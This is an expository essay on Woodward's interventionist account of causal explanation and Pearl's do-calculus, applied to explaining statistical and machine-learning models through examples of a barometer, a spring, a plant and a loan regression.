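# Interventionist causal explanation and the explanation of statistical and machine-learning models

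## Causes, interventions and learned models

Interventionism is an account of causation and causal explanation in the philosophy of science. It holds that one thing causes another if changing the first, in a way that disturbs nothing else, would change the second. On this view, we explain an outcome by showing how it would have differed if its causes had taken other values. The philosopher James Woodward set out the account most fully in his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), and it shares most of its mathematics with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* observes that statisticians and designers of experiments have long treated causes as means of changing their effects, while most philosophers were until recently unsympathetic to the idea.

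Philosophers and computer scientists have since applied the account to machine learning. Institutions now use machine-learning models in medical diagnosis, loan decisions and judgements about reoffending. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that nobody understands why they return the outputs they do (Baron 2023, *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*). One popular remedy is to tell the person affected what would have changed the result, for instance that the bank's model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 4,000 higher. That statement has the form of an explanation in Woodward's sense, but deciding whether it explains anything, and if so whether it explains the model or the world, requires some technical concepts.

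### Observing a value and setting it

A barometer's needle drops before a storm, but pushing the needle down can't bring on a storm. Falling air pressure causes both. A variable is any property or quantity that can take at least two values, and this example has three: the pressure (low or normal), the needle (low or normal) and the storm (yes or no). A *causal graph* has an arrow from each variable to every variable that it directly affects. Here, one arrow goes from the pressure to the needle and another from the pressure to the storm, with no arrow between the needle and the storm. Whether an effect is direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If we add cloud cover, the single arrow from pressure to storm may be replaced by one from pressure to clouds and another from clouds to storm.

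A graph shows which variables depend on which, and *structural equations* specify how. Each variable with causes in the graph has one equation, with the variable on the left and its direct causes on the right, plus an error term if omitted factors also affect it. The variables and their equations make up a causal model.

An *intervention* is a change to one variable that affects an outcome, if at all, only through that variable. A causal model represents an intervention by replacing the variable's equation with one that sets it to the new value, leaving every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes only the arrows into the variable.

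The procedure only works because a structural equation is more than an equality. Pearl (2009), in *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, illustrates this with a circuit in which a multiplier doubles X to produce Y and an adder adds 1 to Y to produce Z, so Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1. If an engineer forces Y to 0, the first equation is deleted and the second stays, so Z becomes 1 while X keeps its value. Algebra allows the same pair to be rewritten as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, with the same solutions. But in a circuit built according to those equations, forcing Y to 0 deletes Y = Z − 1, so X becomes 0 and Z can be anything. Two sets of equations can therefore fit every observed value equally well and still imply different results when someone intervenes.

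In the barometer example, the difference between observing the dial and setting it can be calculated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) works through a case with the same graph, in which a potassium deficiency causes a woman both to eat bananas and to suffer migraines, and its probabilities are reused here. The pressure is low on 20% of days. On those days, the dial reads low with probability 90%, and a storm comes with probability 90%. On all other days, each of these has probability 10%. Given the pressure, the dial and the storm are independent. Someone who sees a low dial should then expect a storm with probability of about 65%, and someone who sees a normal dial, about 12%. If a visitor sets the needle by hand, the dial is no longer evidence about the pressure, and the probability of a storm is 26% wherever the needle points, the same as when nobody has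 looked at the dial.

Pearl's notation distinguishes these two probabilities. P(storm | dial = low) is the ordinary conditional probability of a storm given that we see the dial at low, which is 65% in the example. P(storm | do(dial = low)) is the probability of a storm given that we intervene to set the dial to low, which is 26%. Standard probability theory has no symbol for the second quantity. The expression do(dial = low) refers to a new distribution, generated by the altered equations, and not to an event in the original distribution.

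Some deliberate changes do not count as interventions under Woodward's formal conditions. Suppose an experimenter reads the air pressure and then freely sets a barometer's needle to match. The needle and the storm will still vary together, although the needle has no effect on the storm. The setting must therefore be independent of the pressure, which a randomizing device can ensure. The change must also not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable being changed. If patients recover because receiving an inert drug cheers them up, giving the drug has affected their recovery, but not through the drug itself.

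A well-run randomized experiment also excludes them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* gives it as a paradigm of an intervention. Pearl divides the experiment into two steps. Patients left to themselves choose a treatment partly according to income, diet and age, all of which may also affect recovery. The experimenter first overrides that choice, so that some people who would never have sought the treatment get it, and others who would have sought it get a placebo. The experimenter then assigns patients to the groups by tossing a coin. Since nothing about a patient affects the toss, the experimenter can be confident that patients' backgrounds no longer influence which treatment they get.

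Often nobody can run the experiment, and a constant worry is then a *hidden common cause*, an unmeasured variable that affects two others and so makes them vary together. Air pressure becomes one if the weather records omit it. In a graph, a double-headed arrow between the two affected variables represents a hidden common cause. The best-known dispute of this kind was about smoking. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report linked smoking to lung cancer on the basis of non-experimental studies. The tobacco industry, backed by Ronald Fisher and other prominent statisticians, argued that an unobserved genotype might cause both the cancer and an inborn craving for nicotine. In do-notation, the industry claimed that P(cancer | do(smoke)) = P(cancer). Pearl points out that data on smoking and cancer alone fit both explanations perfectly, so a larger survey would not help. A further measurement could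 help if combined with assumptions about the graph. Pearl suggests measuring tar deposits in the lungs, on the assumption that smoking causes cancer through the tar.

### What a learned model is

A *learned model* is a function that maps inputs to predictions and whose parameters have been fitted to data. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, lists the parts of the most common kind, supervised learning. It starts with a dataset sampled from a system in the world, in which each input is paired with the true answer, such as photographs of animals with the correct labels. The model's *parameters* are its adjustable numbers. A straight line has two, a slope and a height, and a large neural network has billions. An optimization procedure ("training") adjusts the parameters to minimize a *loss function*, which measures the gap between the model's outputs and the true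 answers. The builders usually keep part of the data out of training as a test set. If the error is low there too, the model counts as a success.

This procedure makes no reference to causes. Fitting a model reduces its error in predicting one variable from another, which requires only that the two be associated in the data, for whatever reason. Suppose a forecaster trains a model on many days of barometer readings and storms, with the probabilities given above and no record of the pressure. A well-fitted model will output a storm probability of about 65% for a low reading and 12% for a normal one. If the forecaster turns these probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts, they will be right on 82% of days, against 74% for never forecasting a storm. Testing the model on a test set from the same records will confirm the 82%, but it cannot reveal that the dial has no effect on the weather, because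 the pressure was moving the needle on the test days too. If a coin toss set the needle instead, the same forecasts would be right half the time.

An input can even be an effect of the thing predicted. Wet grass is good evidence of rain, but wetting the grass doesn't make rain more likely. Such an input is fine for pure forecasting, where no one intervenes on it. Problems arise when someone uses the fitted model to infer what would happen if things were different.

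### Three what-if questions

A *what-if question* asks how an outcome would differ under an intervention. Woodward calls it a "what-if-things-had-been-different question". We can ask at least three such questions about a learned model, and they are easy to confuse because they use the same words. To distinguish them, we can give the storm model a second input, wind speed, and assume that low pressure also strengthens the wind.

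Anyone with access to the model can find out what it would have output on another input by changing the number in the dial column, leaving the wind column as it is and running the model again. This takes no knowledge of the weather. The answer is exact, and the test can be repeated as often as they like, with a degree of experimental control that few sciences have. The entry in the dial column is a genuine cause of the model's output.

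To work out what the model would have output if the thing its inputs describe had been different, we need a causal model of how the features behind the inputs depend on one another. We then run the learned model on the resulting inputs. If the air pressure had been higher that morning, the dial would have read higher *and* the wind would have dropped, so both inputs would have changed. The same applies to models of people. Baron describes a loan applicant, Sara, with an income of 60,000 and savings of 20,000. Adding 4,000 to the income field of her application changes one number. If Sara really earned 4,000 more, her savings might well grow too, and then both numbers would change.

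The effect of a change can also depend on how the change comes about. The epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman concluded that the effect of obesity on mortality has no single value, since losing weight by diet and losing it by exercise may have different consequences. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl replies that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical, minimal intervention and does not depend on how it is carried out. That may settle what the symbol means, but it is less help to someone who has to lose weight by a particular method and whose other characteristics will change depending on that method.

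An intervention that changes a model's prediction may not change the target system, the part of the world whose behaviour the model predicts. If someone pushes a barometer's needle up by hand, the forecast improves but the storm still arrives. If someone could raise the air pressure itself, a storm would become less likely both in the forecast and in fact. Working out how each intervention would affect the weather requires a causal model of the weather, which the learned model does not supply, however low its error.

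Baron distinguishes understanding what caused a learned model to return one output rather than another from understanding the causal structure of the system the model represents, understanding how the features behind the inputs (income and postcode, for example) affect each other, and knowing what an individual can control. Baron's paper concerns the first of these and sets a fairly demanding standard, which is that the person must come to hold true beliefs about what caused the output. A feeling of having understood is not enough, since people may find an explanation compelling because it is familiar or gives them a clear plan of action, even when it is wrong about the causes.

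The kind of understanding people need depends on their purpose. A loan applicant who suspects that the entry for race led to a refusal wants to know about the model, because if the suspicion is right, there are grounds to contest the decision, whatever actually makes borrowers default. A doctor who wants to know what makes patients ill is asking about the patients. A correct account of how the model works might not answer that question, since an input can affect a model's prediction without affecting the outcome, as the dial does in the storm model.

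### Woodward, Pearl and Halpern

Woodward, Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern all work with structural equations and interventions, but for different purposes, though Baron speaks of a "Pearl-Woodward framework". Pearl wanted a calculus for working out the results of interventions from a graph and data, even when none of the data come from experiments. Pearl defines an intervention as the replacement of an equation and does not ask what could bring it about. Woodward wants to say what it is for X to cause Y, and would argue in a circle if the definition of an intervention already included the link from X to Y. Woodward therefore treats an intervention as a causal process in its own right, defined with respect to a particular pair of variables. They also measure effects slightly differently. For Y = aX + U, Pearl's effect of setting X to x is the whole resulting value of Y, ax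 + U, whereas Woodward's is the difference in Y between two settings of X, a(x − x′). (These contrasts come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulability, which Woodward wrote, and Pearl might well draw them differently.) Halpern, partly in joint work with Pearl, used the same equations to work out which event actually caused which in single cases, and uses the word "context" for the values of the variables that no equation in the model determines. For learned models, Baron combines Woodward's definition of a cause with Pearl's replacement of values. The choice between the two notions of intervention seems to matter little there, since anyone can overwrite an input directly, but it matters more when the variable is a person's income, which something in the world has to raise.

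## Woodward's definition of a causal explanation

According to Woodward and Hitchcock (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part I*, the dominant view in the second half of the twentieth century was that explaining a fact meant deducing it from a law of nature. The best-known version of this view is Carl Hempel's *deductive-nomological model*, in which an explanation is a sound deductive argument with a law among its essential premises (Woodward, *Explanation*). The conclusion of the argument, the fact to be explained, is the *explanandum*. Woodward's own definition is easiest to understand after seeing two arguments that meet Hempel's requirements but explain nothing.

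When the sun is about 27 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole 10 m tall casts a shadow 20 m long. Given the angle of the sun and that light travels in straight lines, we can deduce the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, and this explains why the shadow is 20 m long. We can deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow equally well, but nobody thinks the pole is 10 m tall because of its shadow. The difference lies in what happens when someone intervenes. If we cut 2 m off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 16 m. If we instead shine a lamp on the last 4 m of the shadow, the shadow also shrinks to 16 m, but the pole is still 10 m tall.

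Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, considers a computer program that calculates the heights of flagpoles from their shadows and the angle of the sun. The length of the shadow explains the program's output, because changing that input changes the output. This matters for learned models, because a program that makes predictions about the world can reverse the explanatory order that two quantities have in the world.

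The other argument comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. All men who regularly take birth control pills fail to become pregnant; Mr Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore Mr Jones fails to become pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills aren't the reason he fails to become pregnant. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, compares him with a Ms Jones, who is fertile, has regular intercourse and takes the pills. She might well become pregnant if she stopped taking them, whereas Mr Jones still wouldn't. Citing the pills therefore gives at least a crude explanation in her case but none in his. Hempel's model can't distinguish between the two cases because it only requires an explanation to show that the outcome was to be expected, not how it could have been otherwise.

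### Four conditions on an intervention

Woodward needs a precise notion of an intervention to state how an outcome would have differed. *Making Things Happen* sets four conditions that an intervention must meet, which Buijsman quotes in full. In these conditions, X is the variable we change, Y is the outcome, and I is whatever changes X, such as a coin toss or an experimenter's decision. For example, a gardener might want to know whether the amount of water a plant receives (X) affects its height (Y).

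1. I must cause X. If the gardener opens a valve but the hose is blocked, the plant gets no more water than before and the experiment hasn't begun.
2. I must be able to act as a switch, so that at some of its settings X depends on I and on nothing else. If the gardener adds a litre a week to whatever rain falls, the total still depends on the weather. Moving the plant into a greenhouse would solve this.
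3. Every causal path from I to Y must go through X. Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, give the example of a high-pressure hose that damages the plant. The hose then affects the plant's height by a route other than the amount of water.
4. I must be statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X. If the gardener gives the most water to the plants in the sunniest bed, those plants may grow taller because of the sun.

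The conditions allow I to be correlated with other causes of Y that lie on the causal path from X to Y. For example, watering a plant changes how much moisture reaches its leaves, which in turn affects its height. Woodward makes the same point about a drug that cures patients by killing a bacterium. Whether a patient is in the treatment group will be correlated with the death of the bacterium, but this doesn't invalidate the trial.

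Researchers sometimes break the switch condition on purpose. In an experiment Woodward mentions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people receive random amounts of money on top of what they already earn. Their total income still depends on their jobs and savings, but it now also varies for a reason unrelated to either. This is a *soft intervention*, and it can teach us a lot about the effects of income. The switch condition therefore describes an ideal experiment, but there are other ways to learn about causes.

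None of the four conditions requires a person to carry out the intervention. When an underground pipe bursts and soaks some of the plants, the burst is an intervention on their water supply if it meets all the conditions. Scientists call such an event a natural experiment.

### The definition and a spring

Suppose we want to explain why a variable Y has the value y. On Woodward's definition, an explanation has two parts: a generalization relating changes in X to changes in Y, and a statement that X actually has the value x. (X can stand for several variables at once.) Together they explain why Y = y if and only if:

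- the generalization and the statements about the actual values are true, or approximately true;
- according to the generalization, Y takes the value y when an intervention sets X to x;
- some intervention would change X from x to a different value x′, and the generalization correctly gives the value y′ that Y would then take, where y′ differs from y.

A spring illustrates the definition. Hooke's law, F = kX, relates the distance X by which someone stretches a spring to the size of the force F with which it pulls back, where k is the spring's stiffness. Let k be 200 newtons per metre. Someone holds the spring at an extension of 0.05 m and asks why it pulls with a force of 10 N. The explanation consists of a generalization, Hooke's law, and the actual value, X = 0.05 m. It satisfies the definition because the law gives the correct force for the actual extension, 200 × 0.05 = 10 N, and also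 gives the 20 N with which the spring would pull if someone stretched it by 0.10 m.

The formula alone does not determine which quantity explains the other. If someone hangs a 10 N weight from the spring and lets it come to rest, the weight sets the force, and the force explains why the extension is 0.05 m. Hooke's law is the same in both cases, but the intervention acts on a different variable in each, and the other variable responds, as with Pearl's two circuits.

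Woodward argues that the generalization about Mr Jones doesn't explain why he isn't pregnant, whichever way we read it. If we read it as a claim only about men who take the pills, it is true but doesn't relate a change in one thing to a change in another. If we read it as a claim that taking the pills makes a difference to whether men become pregnant, it is false. The barometer explanation from the previous section fails because setting the needle doesn't change the weather, and the reversed flagpole argument fails because shortening the shadow doesn't shorten the pole.

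The definition is very undemanding. As Buijsman notes, the generalization may contain errors, and it need only get one alternative outcome right. Taken literally, this lets in too much. Consider the formula

F = 200X + 40,000(X − 0.05)(X − 0.10).

At extensions of 0.05 m and 0.10 m the last term is zero, so the formula agrees with Hooke's law and gives the correct forces. At 0.075 m the true force is 15 N, but the formula gives −10 N, which would mean that the stretched spring was pushing. The formula explains nothing, yet it seems to meet every clause of the definition if we use it only for the two extensions at which it works. We could invent any number of similar formulas.

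Hitchcock and Woodward discuss a formula of this kind for falling objects, and compare it to a broken watch that tells the right time twice a day. To rule out such formulas, they require the generalization to hold for all interventions that set the variables within some neighbourhood of their actual values. For the spring, the generalization must give the right force for every extension slightly above or below 0.05 m. This requirement seems well justified and is best treated as part of the definition from here on.

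### Invariance without laws

Hooke's law also fails under some interventions. Suppose this spring deforms permanently when stretched beyond 0.15 m. The law gives 60 N for an extension of 0.30 m, but the overstretched spring would pull with a different force, or with none if it snapped. Hooke's law is therefore *invariant* under interventions that set the extension anywhere up to 0.15 m, but not under interventions that set it higher. A generalization's invariance is the range of interventions and background changes under which it stays correct. A background change is a change to something the generalization doesn't mention. Hooke's law would still hold if someone repainted the spring or moved it to another room, but not if they heated it until the metal softened.

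For Woodward, an explanatory generalization must survive at least some interventions on the variables that appear in it, as Hooke's law does. Surviving background changes isn't enough, because any true generalization, however accidental, survives countless changes that have nothing to do with it. Woodward gives the example of the statement that all the coins in Bill Clinton's pocket on 8 January 1999 are dimes. This would have stayed true if Mars had been in a different position or China had had a different leader. But it would have been false if someone had slipped a penny into the pocket, because the penny would not have turned into a dime.

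An explanation therefore doesn't need a law that holds without exception. Hitchcock and Woodward illustrate this with an equation for the height of a particular plant,

Y = a₁X₁ + a₂X₂ + U,

where X₁ is the amount of water the plant receives, X₂ is the amount of fertilizer, and U stands for unknown influences. Let a₁ be 2 cm per litre of water a week. If the equation is right about this plant, the gardener can explain why it is 6 cm shorter than it might have been: it got three litres a week less. Nobody would call the equation a law of nature. It fails if the gardener floods the bed, or pours on the whole season's water on the last day. Another plant might receive exactly the same water and fertilizer and grow to a different height. None of this prevents the equation from explaining the height of this plant, as long as it correctly gives the changes that would follow from moderate changes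 in water and fertilizer.

A defender of Hempel could reply that the equation explains only because exact laws of physics and chemistry underlie it. Such laws may well exist, but the gardener doesn't know them and can still say correctly what would have made the plant taller. Woodward suspects that philosophers looked for hidden laws behind the generalizations of biology and economics mainly because they had no workable alternative to the view that explanations need laws.

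Some laws, on the other hand, don't explain in Woodward's sense. One is the law that no material object can accelerate from below the speed of light to above it. According to Woodward, we can't use this law to explain why a particular particle is moving slower than light, because the law gives no conditions under which the particle would move faster. Many people will feel that the law does explain this, but Woodward's definition covers only causal explanation, and he leaves open whether there are other kinds. Invariance also comes in degrees, which Woodward uses to compare the depth of explanations, but a generalization can explain something even if it is invariant only over a narrow range.

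### Why this rather than that

Under Woodward's definition, an explanation always compares the actual outcome with at least one other. In his words, it locates the explanandum "within a space of alternative possibilities". We explain why Y took the value y *rather than* y′, and a different y′ can require a different explanation of the same y.

The spring pulls with 10 N rather than 20 N because someone has stretched it by 0.05 m rather than 0.10 m. If a second spring, also stretched by 0.05 m, pulls with 20 N, the extension can't explain why the first spring pulls less hard, since it is the same for both. We need to treat the stiffness as a variable and say that it is 200 N/m rather than 400 N/m. To explain why the first spring is pulling at all, rather than lying in two pieces, we need to know how far it can stretch before it snaps, which Hooke's law doesn't include. People rarely spell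 out the alternative when they ask for an explanation, so the listener has to work it out from the context.

The cause must be described with the same care. Consider the claim that if the extension were between 0.04 m and 0.06 m, the force would be 10 N. This is a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would be the case if something else were the case. On David Lewis's influential theory, a counterfactual is true if its second half holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which its first half holds. The actual extension is 0.05 m and the actual force is 10 N, so the world most similar to ours is our own, and the claim is true. Woodward explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that, on the interventionist reading, the second half must hold however an intervention makes the first half true. The claim is then false, because setting the extension to 0.06 m would give a force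 of 12 N. The interventionist reading seems better if we want to use counterfactuals to learn about causes, since a person who relied on the claim could get the wrong force.

### Objections

The oldest objection to accounts of this type is that they are circular. Woodward defines what it is for X to cause Y in terms of interventions, but every condition on an intervention refers to causes. Even the statistical independence condition refers to the causes of Y. Woodward accepts that his account can't reduce causation to something non-causal, but none of the conditions concerns whether X causes Y. The gardener has to know that the valve controls the water and that the hose doesn't harm the plant, but doesn't need to know already whether water affects height. If experimenters did need to know such things in advance, they couldn't learn them from experiments.

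In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woodward also argues that his account isn't trivial, because it disagrees with its rivals. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure is a cause of the death on Woodward's account, because the plant would have lived if the gardener had watered it. On theories that require a cause to transmit energy or momentum to its effect, a failure to do something can't be a cause. These replies show that the account has content, but they also mean that we always need some causal knowledge to get more, and the account offers no starting point to someone who doubts all of it.

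A second dispute is about whether interventions must be physically possible. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but it may be physically impossible to intervene on it in Woodward's sense. Anything massive enough to move the moon would probably also pull on the oceans, and so affect the tides by a second route. Woodward replies that the intervention need not be physically possible, as long as Newton's theory lets us calculate what the tides would do if the moon's pull alone were different.

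Other cases are harder because we have no theory to consult and no clear idea of what the change would be, such as turning a raven into a kitten while it remained the same animal. Statisticians such as Paul Holland and Donald Rubin hold that causal claims about things we can't manipulate even in principle are defective or unclear. Race and gender are common examples. Woodward is sympathetic, and suggests replacing the claim that being a raven causes blackness with one about the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment.

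Alexander Reutlinger proposes to drop the requirement that interventions be possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account*, we would imagine that a "miracle", a small violation of the laws of nature, sets X to a new value, and then work out whether Y changes. Luke Glynn makes a similar proposal, partly to escape the charge of circularity. Woodward replies that without causal information it is unclear where to insert the miracle. The two approaches also lead to different conclusions. If we may set any variable to any value, being a kitten rather than a lizard causes an animal to be warm-blooded, a claim that some philosophers find obvious and others obscure.

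It is hard to see what could settle this dispute in general. It doesn't affect explanations of a learned model's output by its inputs, since a programmer can overwrite the entry for race on a loan application whether or not it makes sense to intervene on the applicant's race.

Some metaphysicians object that Woodward doesn't say what makes interventionist counterfactuals true. Suppose that patients with a certain disease would be more likely to recover if an intervention gave them a certain drug. The critics argue that this can't be a bare fact and that something else, such as the laws of nature, must make it true. We could then, they say, define causation in terms of those laws and leave out interventions. Woodward agrees that there will usually be a deeper, biochemical explanation of why the drug works, but doubts that it will be free of counterfactuals, since biochemistry also includes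 claims about what would happen under various conditions. The demand for a basis without counterfactuals comes from a particular view in metaphysics, and scientific practice doesn't support it.

This reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't end the argument. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, acknowledges that someone could give up on the reduction and still argue that laws and mechanisms capture the content of causal claims better than interventionist counterfactuals do. Still, a person can check whether an explanation of the spring or the plant answers the what-if questions correctly without knowing what ultimately makes the answers true.

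Woodward's account is about what a causal claim means, which is that Y would change if an intervention changed X. Nancy Cartwright, a philosopher of science, objects that Woodward has confused causation with one way of testing for it. She argues that we can find causes by other methods, and that we shouldn't withhold the word "cause" where we can't run an experiment. This seems to miss the account Woodward defends, because he allows that purely observational data can confirm a causal claim, and that the claim can be true even when nobody could ever carry out the intervention.

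The last objection concerns the problem that Mr Jones raised. *Relevance, Not Invariance, Explanatoriness, Not Manipulability* (2022) argues that Woodward still hasn't given a satisfactory account of explanatory relevance. Woodward judges the depth of an explanation by the range of changes over which its generalization holds. The article proposes looking instead at the range of circumstances that, according to the explanation, would leave the explanandum unchanged.

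The definition allows an explanation to include irrelevant variables. Because X can stand for several variables at once, it can stand for the spring's extension together with its colour, and we can use the generalization that the force is 200 times the extension whatever the colour. The statement that the spring is red and has an extension of 0.05 m then meets every clause of the definition, since an intervention that changes the extension changes the force. Yet the colour is as irrelevant as Mr Jones's pills. The obvious repair is to require each variable in the explanation to make a difference by itself, under some intervention that holds the others fixed. Woodward's definition of a *direct cause* already has this form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal explanation likewise argues that an explanation of an electrically charged wire's field should leave out the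 wire's colour.

With that repair, the definition handles irrelevance well enough. The article's proposal still has some merit, because it is useful to know that nothing in the room except the extension affects the force, and we can learn this from a list of the factors that do matter only if the list is complete. But this is more a reason to revise Woodward's measure of depth than to give up the definition.

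### Strevens and the mechanists

Michael Strevens bases his theory of explanation on removing what makes no difference. He starts from all the causal influences on an event that fundamental physics describes, and arranges them as premises from which it follows that the event occurs. He then deletes or weakens each premise as far as possible while the conclusion still follows. What remains is the explanation. If a rock breaks a window, the exact shape of the rock affects how the glass shatters but not whether it does, so the shape is removed. Mr Jones's pills would be removed too, because it follows from his being a man that he won't become pregnant.

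Strevens and Woodward therefore agree about the pills but test for relevance in different ways, Strevens by deleting premises and Woodward by intervening on variables. Unlike Woodward, Strevens also holds that an explanation in biology or economics ultimately depends on its connection with the underlying physics, and that the different physical processes it covers must be sufficiently alike. On his view, a single explanation of why glass breaks can't cover both rocks and sonic booms. Critics complain that it is unclear how alike the processes must be and how anyone outside physics could tell. Woodward's account avoids this problem because the gardener's plant equation only has to give correct results for interventions on water and fertilizer.

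Mechanists, such as the philosopher Carl Craver, think that explaining something means describing the parts of the system that produces it, and how those parts are organized and interact. On this view, a randomized trial may establish that a drug causes recovery, but it leaves out the mechanism by which the drug works. Craver makes the same criticism of the much more detailed Hodgkin–Huxley model of how nerve cells fire, one of the great successes of neuroscience. The model included a role for membrane channels but not the molecular machinery that opens and closes them, so Craver considers it only a "mechanism sketch".

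On Woodward's definition, the result of the trial is already an explanation, though a thin one, because it correctly describes how the chance of recovery would differ without the drug. Woodward's approach and the mechanists' are compatible up to a point. Craver uses Woodward's account to define what it means for one part of a mechanism to affect another. Stuart Glennan instead defines causation by mechanisms, so that X causes Y roughly when a mechanism connects them. The disagreement matters in practice when a model is opaque. If Woodward is right, someone who can only change the inputs and observe the outputs may still be able to explain why the model gave one output rather than another. A mechanist who asks for all the relevant detail would want to know what happens inside the model.

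## What a fitted statistical equation explains

The gardener's equation for the height of a plant has the same form as a *regression*, probably the most common kind of statistical equation. A regression gives an outcome as a weighted sum of other variables. The weights are its *coefficients*, and statisticians usually choose them to minimize the total squared error on the data. Hitchcock and Woodward assumed that the gardener's coefficients correctly describe what more water or fertilizer would do. But fitting a regression to records produces coefficients whether or not they correctly describe the effects of such changes.

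Textbooks distinguish between using a regression to describe a pattern in data and using it to make causal claims. Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, suggests that the difference is whether the equation is invariant under interventions. An equation can predict every outcome perfectly and still lack this invariance.

### A perfect prediction

Suppose a bank wants to predict how well applicants will repay their loans. Its records give each past borrower's income I and savings S, both in thousands, and a repayment score Y, which is higher for people who repaid more reliably. Borrowers also differ in how cautious they are with money, C, which the bank doesn't measure. Income and caution are independent. The causal model is

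S = 0.2I + C

Y = I + 2C.

People save a fifth of their income, plus an amount that depends on their caution. Income and caution both make them more reliable about repaying. Savings do not appear in the second equation, so they have no effect on repayment. Caution is a hidden common cause of savings and repayment, just as air pressure was a common cause of the needle's movement and the storm.

The bank can't observe caution, but income and savings together reveal it. The first equation gives C = S − 0.2I, and substituting this into the second gives

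Y = I + 2(S − 0.2I) = 0.6I + 2S.

A regression on the bank's records will therefore yield the learned model f = 0.6I + 2S. It will make no errors on the training data or on a test set from the same population.

An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10 has a caution of 10 − 8 = 2, so the repayment score will be 40 + 4 = 44. The model's prediction is also 24 + 20 = 44. If a relative then gives the applicant 3, which goes into savings, the prediction rises to 24 + 26 = 50. The repayment score is still 44, because the gift has changed neither income nor caution.

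The equation Y = 0.6I + 2S was true of every borrower in the records, but it is false of this applicant after the gift. It would also be false after a smaller gift, since any increase in savings raises the prediction without changing repayment. The equation is not invariant under interventions on savings, so it does not explain Y in terms of S. Woodward warns against confusing invariance with breadth. A generalization can correctly describe a wide range of systems, as the bank's equation describes a whole population, and still break down when someone intervenes on one of them.

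### Reading the coefficients

People often read a regression coefficient as the effect of raising one variable by one unit while the others stay the same. Both coefficients in the bank's equation are wrong on this reading. Raising someone's savings by 1 doesn't change repayment, although the coefficient on savings is 2. Raising someone's income by 1 improves repayment by 1, although the coefficient on income is 0.6.

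The coefficients do correctly describe how scores differ between borrowers. If two borrowers have the same income, the one with 1 more in savings must be more cautious by 1 and will score 2 higher. If two borrowers have the same savings and one earns 1 more, the higher earner must be less cautious by 0.2, having saved no more out of a higher income. The extra income adds 1 to the score and the lower caution subtracts 0.4, so the higher earner scores 0.6 higher.

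The table gives the prediction and the repayment score for the applicant under several changes.

| Change | Prediction f | Repayment Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 44 |
| Someone types 41 into the income field | 44.6 | 44 |
| Income rises to 41 and savings respond, rising to 10.2 | 45 | 45 |
| Income rises to 41 and someone holds savings at 10 | 44.6 | 45 |
| Savings rise to 13 | 50 | 44 |

The prediction is still correct after an ordinary pay rise, because savings rise too and make up the missing 0.4. So the equation is invariant under some interventions on income, but not under any on savings. This is not enough to show that it explains repayment by income, because to work out what a pay rise would do, we also need to know how savings respond to income, and the equation doesn't include this. If something stops savings from responding, its prediction will be wrong.

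Cartwright points out that "invariance" and "intervention" have different senses in different theorems, and complains that Woodward and others stretch "invariance" until it no longer seems a natural term. The lending example suggests that we can use the word without confusion if we always say which interventions we mean.

The bank could also fit a regression on income alone. Since income and caution are independent, the coefficient would be 1, which is the true effect of income. The predictions would be worse, because they would ignore caution. Adding savings would remove every prediction error, so a bank that chose its variables by predictive accuracy would add savings, even though the coefficient on income would then no longer equal its true effect.

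### Autonomy

Economists found early on that an equation with only a few variables would fit one set of data well and then break down on the next. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo discussed this problem under the name of *autonomy* in a 1944 monograph. An equation is autonomous if it stays the same when other equations in the system change. Hoover (2012) reports in *On the Reception of Haavelmo's Econometric Thought* that many regard the monograph as the foundation of modern econometrics but interpret its significance in very different ways.

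Suppose the government introduces a tax break, and people start to save two-fifths of their income instead of one-fifth. The savings equation becomes S = 0.4I + C. The repayment equation, Y = I + 2C, doesn't change, so it is autonomous with respect to this reform, but the bank's equation isn't. The applicant with an income of 40 and caution of 2 now has savings of 18, and the bank predicts 24 + 36 = 60 instead of 44. If the bank refits its model to new records, it will get Y = 0.2I + 2S. An analyst who saw the coefficient on income drop from 0.6 to 0.2 might conclude that income matters less for repayment than it used to, even though only people's saving behavior has changed.

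A contribution to *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* distinguishes two versions of autonomy. Ragnar Frisch, who introduced the idea, meant a feature of the economy itself, such as a parameter that stays the same when other things change. Tjalling Koopmans applied the term to models, and called a relation autonomous if we can move it from one model to another. The repayment equation meets both descriptions here, since we can combine it with either savings rule.

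Woodward treats the relationships that econometricians call autonomous as the same ones he calls invariant. He thinks it supports his account that econometricians, like physicists, look for invariant relationships whatever their views on the philosophy of explanation. He also notes that Pearl acknowledges a debt to the econometric tradition of reading equations as claims about hypothetical experiments.

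However, autonomy doesn't help the bank make predictions, because the autonomous equation contains caution, which the bank can't measure. The equation the bank can use will stop working as soon as people's saving habits change.

### Explaining and predicting

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers in many fields conflate explaining with predicting, and that the difference affects every stage of their work. She defines explanatory modelling as using statistical models to test causal hypotheses, and predictive modelling as using them to predict new observations. She reports a search of 1,072 articles in two leading information systems journals, in which only 52 empirical articles made predictive claims and only seven of those modelled or tested prediction properly. A common mistake is to infer predictive power from how closely a model fits the data used to build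 it.

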